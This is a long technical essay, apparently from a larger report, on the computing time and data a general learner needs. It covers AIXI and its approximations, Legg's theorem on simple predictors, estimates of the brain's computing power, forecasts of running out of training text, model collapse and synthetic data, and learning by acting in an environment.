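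Schmidhuber argued that almost all problems are so large that c hardly matters. To test this, suppose the proof is 1,000 bits long, so that c is about 10^301 steps. If the fastest program needs n² steps, c is larger than that until n reaches about 10^150. Nobody could write down a problem that large, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. If the fastest program needs 2^n steps, c stops dominating when n is about 1,000, which fits on two lines of text. But the program then needs about 10^300 steps, so nobody could solve the problem even without c.

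The result is the same for any other running time. The delay becomes unimportant only when the fastest program needs about as many steps as the delay, so if the delay is too long to wait for, the program would take too long as well. The delay is short enough only if the proof is tiny. In a year, a computer performing 10^18 steps a second could try every 84-bit string (about ten characters of text) at one step each. Schmidhuber's claim is therefore true of almost all imaginable problems, but of practically none that anybody could solve.

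These figures are for blind search, which goes through every string of symbols in order of length. A good theorem prover does not do this, and it might find in an hour a proof that blind search would never reach. Hutter's method could use such a prover, but the speed would then come from the prover, and neither Levin's theorem nor Hutter's gives a way to build one.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine is meant to avoid blind search by improving the program that does the searching. It starts with an ordinary program for choosing actions and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, all the machine's current code, the environment and the reward to maximise. It looks for a proof that switching to specific new code now would give a higher expected reward than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine switches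 to that code.

This condition is stricter than requiring the new code to be better than the old. The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, even though the search might find something better still. The new code can also replace the proof searcher, and an early improvement there would speed up everything that follows.

The first improvement is hard to get. The initial searcher has no more guidance than Hutter's, there is no general limit on how long it takes to find a useful proof, and some good changes have no proof. Programmers usually try a change and measure the result rather than prove that it will increase a program's expected success in the world. The machine also needs correct axioms about its environment, which are easy to write for chess but very hard for an office or a hospital.

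A Gödel machine can start with the best software available, losing only the computing time that its searcher uses. But until the searcher finds an improvement, all the machine's ability comes from software somebody else wrote. Goertzel classes the Gödel machine, along with AIXItl, as a physically infeasible agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent that Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, drops the requirement for proof and tests each change on programming tasks instead.

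### The Monte Carlo agent

The first agent built directly from AIXI that could learn several games on an ordinary computer did not search all programs. Joel Veness and his co-authors, who included Hutter, called AIXI "by no means an algorithmic solution" in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2009) replaced each half of AIXI's formula with an approximation that needs much less computing time.

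For prediction they used context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. One tree might look only at the last bit, while another might look at the last three bits if the last one was a 0. For each context, the tree counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next, and estimates:

```
P(next bit is 1) = (ones + ½) / (ones + zeros + 1)
```

After nine 1s and one 0, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is 9.5/11, or 86%. There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. Context tree weighting, a data compression technique, averages all their predictions and gives simpler trees more weight. Because the trees share branches, the computer stores each count once, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to the maximum number of bits the trees look back. This is Solomonoff induction with context trees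 in place of programs.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. In each simulation, it picks an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It then draws the environment's response at random from the context trees' predictions, and repeats these steps up to a fixed horizon. After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, it takes the action with the highest average reward. Go programs were already using this kind of search when the agent was built.

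The agent began each game without knowing the rules. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses one point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Kuhn poker is a betting game with three cards. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, and the rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. The table lists the resources that the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level on a workstation with eight processor cores.

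| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-square maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
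| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The highest possible average against this opponent in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.06, so the agent played almost perfectly. It took five million cycles to reach that level in a game with a three-card deck. Across the games, it matched or beat two other general learners that Veness and colleagues programmed for comparison. This was a success for a theory that critics had dismissed as unusable.

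Hutter stressed that the same agent adapted to all these games without any domain knowledge. The agent wasn't given the rules, but the researchers adjusted how many bits it looked back (32 to 96), how many cycles it planned ahead (2 to 12) and how quickly it stopped trying random actions for each game. Most of the games also required little planning. A much cruder planner scored within 0.05 of the full agent in every game except Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. In that game, the cruder planner averaged −0.97 and the full agent averaged 3.97.

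The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with a 17 × 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10^60 possible states. The agent could not see the whole maze. It received 16 bits per cycle, covering the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in a direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. But it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

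The agent's memory and planning settings probably explain its trouble in the corridors. Each cycle's action, observation and reward took up 26 bits, and the agent looked back 96 bits, so it remembered less than four cycles. It also planned only four cycles ahead. In an empty corridor, with nothing of interest within either range, it had little basis for preferring one direction. Its failure to chase ghosts may have another cause, since Veness and colleagues list no reward for eating one.

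Giving the agent a longer memory would not have been a simple fix. Computing time grows only in proportion to the depth of the trees, but the number of contexts can double with each extra bit, and the agent has to encounter a context several times before its counts for that context are useful. Veness and colleagues wrote that it was unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration by hand, because AIXI's own way of weighing exploration needed too much computation at any realistic horizon.

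### What later approximations have done

Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant of this agent would learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, which he said would be "sensational". By 2015 a single method had reached superhuman scores in many Atari games, but it used deep neural networks. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, attribute that success largely to how well such networks scale. They describe AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour that were not intended to be efficient.

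Their own experiments show how quickly a list of hypotheses grows. The agent moved around a small grid of tiles, looking for one that gave a reward. A complete list of 6 × 6 grids with only two kinds of tile has 2^36 entries, or about 70 billion, which was more than the computer's memory could hold. In one version, they therefore told the agent the layout and left it to find the tile with the reward, which left only 36 possibilities. In another, they used a model that keeps a separate estimate for each tile.

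*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) enlarges the set of models that an agent has time to use. Its trees branch on logical statements about the history instead of on the latest bits. A designer could include a statement such as "the agent has already visited this room", which stays relevant long after the visit. With D statements, the method averages over 2^(2^D) models in time proportional to D.

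Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, built on this and called the result "the richest direct approximation of AIXI known to date". A human operator can give their agent new models while it is running, and the agent shifts weight towards those that predict its rewards best. They tested it on tasks that included controlling an epidemic in a network of contacts. The operator saves the agent much computing time by supplying good hypotheses, but finding them is a large part of what a general learner is supposed to do.

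Recent theoretical work aims to avoid searching the tree of possible futures. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions and keeps improving its estimates of their value, so it does not need an exhaustive search. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further with an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward over a fixed number of later cycles from what followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. With ten available actions, it makes ten predictions per cycle and does not have to consider the 10^40 futures that AIXI faces over twenty cycles.

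Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually gets as close to optimal behaviour as its designer likes, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. They give no limit on how long this takes, and they can meet the condition in general only with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. For their experiments, they used a computable version based on context trees and compared it with Veness's agent in three small environments.

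The 2009 agent was still a standard of comparison 17 years later. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) lists practical approximations of AIXI as "a key area of interest". Direct approximation has produced better agents, but the published tests are still far from the tasks that a median person can do.

### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

Legg wrote in 2008 that all attempts to make the theory practical had been "a mere shadow" of the original. He asked whether researchers had not found the right way to do it or had run into a more fundamental problem. He had already proved one fundamental limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which considers predictors that a computer can run with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

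Every such predictor fails on some sequence. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Writing down the opposite of each guess produces a sequence that defeats it. The first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, and so on. It gets every bit of the sequence 101010… wrong. The same method works against any such predictor, however sophisticated. The program that writes the sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions to flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

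Now suppose that a predictor p can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must have a complexity of more than n. Since that sequence is hardly more complex than p, the predictor itself must have a complexity of roughly n or more:

```
if p learns every sequence with K ≤ n, then K(p) > n − constant
```

A short definition like Solomonoff's can cover every computable sequence only because no computer has to run it. A runnable predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity has to be a long program. Legg also proved that some predictors that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits are only slightly longer than n bits. But for n above roughly 1,000, no proof can establish that any particular program is one of them. He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

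Flipping a predictor's output takes almost no time, so the argument also applies to computing time. A predictor that uses a given number of steps per bit will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. No learner can handle every environment that takes as long to compute as the learner itself.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to practical AI than it first appears, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute and may not occur in the real world. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit.

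But this predictor is extremely slow. After 50 bits, it must run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each to guess the next bit, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps a second about 160,000 years. A learner can therefore be short and very general if speed doesn't matter. Legg did not establish how complex a fast general learner has to be. He suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors' resources, but warned that this would make the analysis much harder.

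### What the brain shows about computing time

People have general intelligence, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so these figures don't show that general intelligence needs an impossibly large computer. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. On that estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. The supercomputer that would need 40,000 years for one cycle of AIXItl could perform that many in 12 days.

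The brain therefore shows that an algorithm can run in a feasible amount of computing time, at least if a computer can do what neurons do. This does not mean that a feasible version of AIXI exists, because people do well in the environments they live in, and there is no reason to think that they would do well across all computable ones. The brain is also consistent with Legg's theorem, because the brain is not simple. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can store two bits, so the instructions for building a brain could contain up to six billion bits.

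An algorithm that runs quickly can still take a very long time to find. Suppose that a six-billion-bit program, about the size of the human genome, could develop into a learner as good as a person, and that it came with the proof that AIXItl requires. With l set to six billion, AIXItl would do at least as well by Hutter's standard, but it would take 2^(6 billion) times as long, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. If only a thousandth of the genome mattered, the factor would still have 1.8 million digits.

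Evolution produced the brain without trying every possible genome, because it could build on small changes that helped. Even so, Ajeya Cotra estimated in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI that the nervous systems of all the animals involved performed about 10^41 operations. The same supercomputer would need about three million billion years to perform that many.

The estimate is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Unlike evolution, engineers can aim directly at intelligence, copy ideas from the brain and use learning methods that adjust millions of numbers at once. These advantages could make their search far shorter. But evolution may have been lucky. Even if it rarely produces intelligent life, any observers will find that it did so on their own planet, so its success on Earth does not show that a second search of the same size would probably succeed.

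If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, the largest computers are already more than fast enough to run an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The computing time that AIXItl needs is therefore no reason to expect a long wait for hardware. How soon a working machine arrives then depends on how quickly somebody finds such an algorithm, and people have had the brain as an example for as long as they have been trying.

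## How much data a general learner needs and where it comes from

A general learner can in theory manage with very little data, but developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. By some forecasts, developers will run out of human writing within a few years. If a general machine needs more data than people can supply, it could be a long way off even though computers are fast enough.

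### The limit on Solomonoff's errors

Hutter gives the limit that Solomonoff proved for the total error of his predictions, apart from a constant that depends on the reference computer:

```
expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)²  ≤  (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)
```

Here μ is the process that generates the data, and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The total covers every prediction the method ever makes. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, the limit for a process whose shortest description is 1,000 bits is about 347. A forecast of 50% for a bit that is certain to be 1 has a squared error of 0.25, so about 1,400 such forecasts would reach the limit. Any others would have to be almost perfect, even if the data went on forever.

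The reason is simplest when the process involves no chance. All programs together start with a weight of at most 1, and the true 1,000-bit program has a weight of 2^(−1000). Suppose the method always guesses the bit that the programs with more total weight predict. Each wrong guess then eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below 2^(−1000). It can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, which limits the method to 1,000 wrong guesses. These mistakes can come late, since a process can print zeros for a million bits and then change.

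If the process does involve chance, even a predictor that knows μ will make errors. Hutter limits how many more Solomonoff's method makes:

```
extra errors  ≤  H + √(4·E·H + H²),   where H is about ln 2 · K(μ)
```

E is the number of errors the best possible predictor makes. For a 1,000-bit process, H is about 693. If E is 10,000, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 6,000 more errors, or 60% more. If E is a million, it makes at most about 53,000 more errors, or 5% more.

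These numbers are small because 1,000 bits is a short description. A telephone directory with a million random seven-digit numbers contains about 23 million bits, and no learner can infer those numbers from anything else. A machine meant to know many unrelated facts has to get each one from some source. But when the data follow a simple rule, Solomonoff's method finds the rule from almost the least data possible, although it needs unlimited computing time.

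### Background knowledge and the reference computer

Hutter also considers a learner that receives background knowledge, z, before it starts, as when someone reads the rules of a card game before learning to play. K(μ) in the limit on total error then becomes K(μ|z), the length of the shortest program that describes the process with the help of z. If the background reduces the complexity from 1,000 bits to 100, the limit falls from 347 to about 35. The learner still has to take in the other 900 bits by reading the background.

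For this reason, Hutter sees no need to build knowledge into AIXI. A teacher can present it in the first few cycles in almost any format. The teacher could even present special-purpose algorithms this way, but Hutter says it would then be "cheating" to claim that nobody had put them into the system. He calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

Knowledge can also enter through the choice of reference computer. Switching to a different one can add the length of a translation program to K(μ), which raises the limit on total error in proportion. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language can easily take up 100,000 bits, which is only 12.5 kilobytes.

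| Situation | Complexity left to learn | Limit on total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No background knowledge | 1,000 bits | 347 |
| Useful background knowledge | 100 bits | 35 |
| Reference computer that needs a 100,000-bit translation program | up to 101,000 bits | 35,000 |

Hutter writes that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the choice of reference computer. That is fair for a learner that sees trillions of bits, because the amount the choice adds stays the same however much data arrives. But a limit of 35,000 guarantees nothing useful for a learner that has only a few thousand examples. The choice can also help the learner, since a reference computer with the rules of the card game built in would lower K(μ) just as reading them does. So the claim that a general learner needs little data means little until somebody specifies what the learner starts with.

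### What evolution may have stored

People start with a great deal of information, perhaps including the shortcuts that Hutter thought evolution might have stored in human genes. He based this idea on a number called Ω, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips will eventually stop.

Anyone who knew the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω could find out whether any program of up to 1,000 bits ever stops. They would run all programs in parallel and, whenever one stopped, add its weight to a running total, where a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). Once the total reached the number formed by the known digits, any program of up to 1,000 bits that was still running would never stop, because its weight would otherwise push the total above Ω.

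Many mathematical questions have this form. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false only if a short program that looks for a counterexample eventually stops. A thousand digits of Ω, which fit into 125 bytes, would settle an enormous number of such questions. But the time needed to calculate n digits grows faster with n than any function a computer can calculate.

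Hutter suggests that evolution could have coded "something like Ω" into the genes. Evolution can't have calculated many digits of Ω, because it is a physical process, and the 10^41 operations Cotra estimated for it are far too few. But a weaker version of the objection is plausible, in which genes hold shortcuts that are merely slow to find, such as a tendency to see the world as separate objects that still exist when out of sight.

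Besides the genes and the brain, which Hutter mentions, engineers could get some of this information from human writing. The people who wrote it had these shortcuts, and their explanations show which distinctions they drew and which possibilities they thought worth considering. There is certainly enough writing. The human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024 take up about 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times as much.

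A large collection of text does not necessarily contain the shortcuts, because people seldom write down what everybody can do without thinking, such as keeping their balance on a bus. Still, the objection is much stronger against a short program meant to learn everything from nothing than against a developer who starts with such a collection.

### Training sequences

The order of the training material matters as well as the amount. In 1989 Solomonoff described a learning system that would work through a "training sequence" of problems, ordered from easy to hard, and reuse parts of earlier solutions in later ones. He also stressed the design of such sequences in his later work.

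Solving an easier problem first can greatly shorten a search. Levin search may need 35,000 years to find a 40-bit program that runs in one second. Suppose the program consists of two 20-bit halves, and the first half is enough to solve an easier problem. The search solves that problem within 12 days. If the system then gives that half a three-bit name, the full solution is only 23 bits long, and the search finds it within another 97 days. But somebody has to choose the right easier problem, and a teacher who can do that already knows something about the solution.

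Hutter gives similar advice for training an agent with rewards. The teacher should start with simple tasks and reward about half of the agent's outputs, which maximises the information in each reward. A yes-or-no signal carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. If the agent succeeds only 1% of the time, the average signal carries about 0.08 bits, so a thousand attempts yield about 81 bits instead of 1,000.

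Textbooks and school curricula are training sequences too, and people have already written a large number of them.

### Children and language models

A learner can acquire language from a modest number of words, as children do. BabyLM, a competition for language models that learn from small amounts of text, limits entrants to 100 million words because a child encounters no more than that by about the age of 13. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the figures for several of their largest models. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so a model that trains on 30 trillion tokens processes about 24 trillion words, or 240,000 times the BabyLM limit.

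The ratio overstates how badly these models learn. A child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things, and starts with whatever evolution has stored. The models learn law, medicine and several programming languages, and no 13-year-old knows all of these. Much of the extra text supplies facts that no learner could deduce, like those in a telephone directory. Learning language itself seems to take far less text. In BabyLM's first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and basic understanding than models trained on trillions of words.

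A developer also has to train a model on the data only once. Every child has to learn to read, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as needed. Each copy can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, much as Hutter's learner needs less data once it has read the background.

Sceptics object that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that a system which needs so much data will fail whenever the world changes. It is no longer tenable to claim, as some of them do, that such systems can do little more than repeat what they have read. Genewein and colleagues list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) among the recent results of AI systems, and because these algorithms were new, no training text contained them. But a system can discover new algorithms and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job, so the objection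 about speed of learning stands. It is a reason to expect that some jobs will be hard to automate, though it does not show how many.

### When human text runs out

Even if it is acceptable to use a lot of data, developers may run out of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public human text exists and when developers will have used all of it. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The full estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion.

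Developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse. But a model benefits from training on the same text several times, so Villalobos and colleagues multiply the stock by three to five. After both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 contained about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, slightly more than the whole stock of text. The published projection, which also accounts for growth in computing power, has the same median date for running out of text, with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. The text would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more of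 it to make the models cheaper to use.

With growth this fast, finding more text does not help for long. Private messages and closed social media platforms might bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also be a serious breach of privacy.

The same researchers have already revised this date once. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that about half of it had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, but later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better. This made the estimated stock five times as large, and the discovery that models can train on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. A forecast of when the data will run out therefore depends heavily on what developers know how to use.

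Later assessments place the shortage earlier. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, the research group behind the earlier forecasts, considers it plausible that general-purpose public text will run out before 2027. It still expects enough data of all kinds to last until 2030, partly because images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Stanford HAI notes that some leading researchers believe high-quality text has already run out. New human writing will not make up the shortfall, because AI had generated about half of newly published online articles by early 2025, according to an analysis by the company Graphite.

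### Getting more from the same text

Developers could respond to a shortage of text by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power normally does, but that progress would then level off.

Better training methods can raise that ceiling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, rereading the text more times or using a larger model eventually made predictions on new text worse, because the model had begun to memorise its training text. They fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small.

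They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) did better together than they had estimated a single model of unlimited size would do. They extrapolated that the standard method would need about five times as much data to match the best combination. When they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

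Solomonoff's method also averages many predictors, and in both cases extra computing replaces data. Kim and colleagues report that computing power for training grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%, so replacing data with computing should become more attractive. But their experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the claim that the saving will hold for training sets 100,000 times as large is only a projection. If it does hold, a fivefold saving would equal nearly two years of growth in training sets, though most of the 240,000-fold difference in data between a model and a child would remain.

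### Training on the output of other models

Language models can also generate training text for new models. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would produce 30 trillion words in less than a year, but a new model may not learn anything from that text.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed how training on model-generated data can do harm. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If the next model is trained on 1,000 of the first model's sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the second model has no information about the disease, and neither does any model trained only on the second model's output. Over many generations, more and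 more rare cases disappear. Each model also passes its mistakes to its successors, and these mistakes add up.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 125 million parameters, further trained on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task, but they predicted real articles less well and began to produce strange text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, predictions worsened only slightly.

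The result is a reason to be careful when using the web as a source, but it is weak evidence that limits on data will stop progress. Developers can keep the human text they already have and choose which generated text to use. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a 2025 study by researchers at Meta, tested mixtures of human and generated text with more than 1,000 language models. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals. But with large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than those trained on original text alone. Models trained only on generated textbooks did worse in many subjects than those trained on ordinary web text.

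*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar gain, with training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, though the paper comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data services. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on generated text. They gave more accurate facts than other models of their size after training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. One of them declined to answer 67% of questions about things outside its source material, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. These savings are partly due to how the tokens are counted, since the totals leave out the human text used to train the models that wrote the material. The savings still matter to a developer, who can use an existing model to generate the text.

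Generated text does not replace human text for the largest models. Stanford HAI concludes that mixing generated and real data speeds up training but does not produce a better final model than real data does. It also concludes that success with purely generated text has not carried over to large general-purpose models.

### Adding information with a checker

A model that only rephrases what it has read adds no new facts, but a checker can add information by separating right answers from wrong ones. Searching for answers and checking them therefore turns computing time into new training data. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. The checker picks out the correct solution, and the next model trains on it and becomes more likely to solve similar problems on the first attempt.

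Generating training data works best where results are easy to check. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. A program can test software, and a proof checker can accept or reject each step of a proof. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model began with tens of millions of tokens of human-made material and generated trillions of tokens.

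An imperfect checker sets a limit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical case in which a verifier rejects generated samples that lie too far from its own estimate. Roughly, the error that remains is:

```
error  ≈  variance / n  +  error from the verifier
```

Here n is the number of generated samples. Suppose the variance is 100 and the verifier contributes 1 to the error. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 cuts the error from 2 to 1.01, but even a billion samples can't bring it below 1. Similarly, a flawed judge of essays or business plans would pass on its flaws, however many examples a model wrote. Search also fails if the model never produces a correct answer for the verifier to select.

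### Whether data is a blocker or a cost

Solomonoff's theory and children's language learning both suggest that the data shortage comes from current methods, and that general intelligence does not inherently require so much data. Solomonoff's method needs little more data than the complexity of what it has to learn, and a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a model sees. Neither gives developers a method they can use today. Developers can still ease the shortage by spending money to buy data, generate it or use less of it.

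Villalobos and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the price of paying people to write new training text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers consider this uneconomical for general training, and they are right, since much of the writing would be poor. Developers are already buying smaller amounts of better text. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay for the use of New York Times articles in training. That year, a model called Olmo 3 scored 78% on a demanding school mathematics competition after its developers had carefully selected and cleaned a relatively small training set. The much larger Grok 4 scored about 93%, so careful selection made up for some, but not all, of the difference in scale.

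Generating data takes computing time instead of paid human work, because the model has to make many attempts and a program or another model has to check them. Developers can clearly afford this for mathematics and software, and a shortage of human text is unlikely to delay a machine that is good at those subjects. In 2023 Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI systems, which seems reasonable for AI progress as a whole.

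The risk is higher for a machine that has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks, because some of those tasks leave few records and offer no reliable way to check the work. Therapists rarely release recordings of their sessions, and companies negotiate large deals in private. Nobody can verify within minutes whether a therapist's remark helped or a negotiator's concession was wise. More web text would not solve either problem. A machine might learn such work from general knowledge and a few examples, as people do, or it might have to practise and wait for the results.

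## Learning by acting in an environment

Practice differs from reading because the learner's own actions determine what it observes. A trainee negotiator who always accepts the first offer never finds out how much more the other side would have paid, and one who insults a client may not get a second meeting. Recordings of other negotiators provide some of this missing information, but the learner can also draw wrong conclusions from them about the effects of its own actions.

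### What recordings leave out

Genewein and colleagues warn that data about other people's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. Suppose a hospital's records show which patients received an antibiotic but leave out the blood tests that the doctors had seen. Half of the patients had a bacterial infection, and the doctors gave the drug to exactly those patients. A model trained to continue such records has no blood tests either, so it will give the drug to about half of its own patients at random. Because everyone who got the drug in the records was infected, the model then treats its own prescription as evidence and predicts an infection with certainty, although the true chance is still 50%. More records of the same kind would not correct this error, but a model that prescribed the drug and observed the results would soon learn to correct it. Genewein and colleagues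 say that newer models are less prone to such "self-delusions", but they don't know whether the improvement will continue.

An agent that acts for itself sometimes has to give up reward to learn. Hutter gives an example with two actions, each with a fixed but unknown penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent tries the first action and receives a penalty of 2. The second action's penalty is 2.5 on average, so an agent that minimises only its next penalty will repeat the first action forever. Trying the second action once adds 0.5 on average, but there is a one in four chance that its penalty is only 1. Switching to it would then save 1 in every later cycle, so the average saving is 0.25 per cycle. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than two cycles follow it.

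Finding something out by trial can take far longer than learning it by watching. Suppose one of 1,048,576 codes opens a lock, so that the code takes 20 bits to describe. A predictor that watches someone else enter the code repeatedly needs to get only about 20 bits wrong before it knows the code. An agent that has to try codes itself may fail 1,048,575 times. Hutter shows that this is unavoidable for any agent without prior knowledge:

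```
errors when predicting:   up to about K(μ)
errors when acting:       up to about 2^K(μ)
```

The difference disappears if somebody tells the agent the code, or gives it enough clues, in the first few cycles.

### Mistakes that last forever

A wrong code costs only one attempt. In the "heaven and hell" example, the first action decides every later reward. If the agent runs for 1,000 cycles and heaven pays 1 per cycle, the totals are:

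| First action | If 0 leads to heaven | If 1 leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Coin flip | 500 on average | 500 on average |

The coin flip does reasonably well on average, but each run still ends with all of the reward or none of it. A faster computer would not help, because the agent has no evidence before its first action and cannot use any it gets afterwards. Each environment takes only a few bits to describe, so a predictor would make very few errors in it, but the agent's possible loss keeps growing without limit for as long as it runs.

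Hutter suggested a fairer way of scoring, which counts the first action as one wrong decision instead of 1,000 lost rewards. He claimed that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every relevant problem. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau later proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, even in the long run. Aslanides and colleagues explain that this happens because AIXI doesn't explore enough.

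People seldom have to make such a choice blindly, because somebody has usually made the mistake before and others have learned of it. For example, nobody needs to test whether cyanide is poisonous. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has the same advantage, so recorded data is especially valuable for avoiding mistakes that an agent can make only once.

### A prior that stops AIXI exploring

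AIXI decides which experiments are worth their cost by consulting its prior, the starting weights of all the programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly an unlucky prior can mislead it. They start with any habit that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing. They then describe a punishing world, which behaves normally while the agent keeps the habit but never pays any reward again once the agent breaks it. With a suitable reference computer, the punishing world gets a very large weight:

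```
new prior  =  1/2 · (punishing world)  +  ε/2 · (ordinary prior)
```

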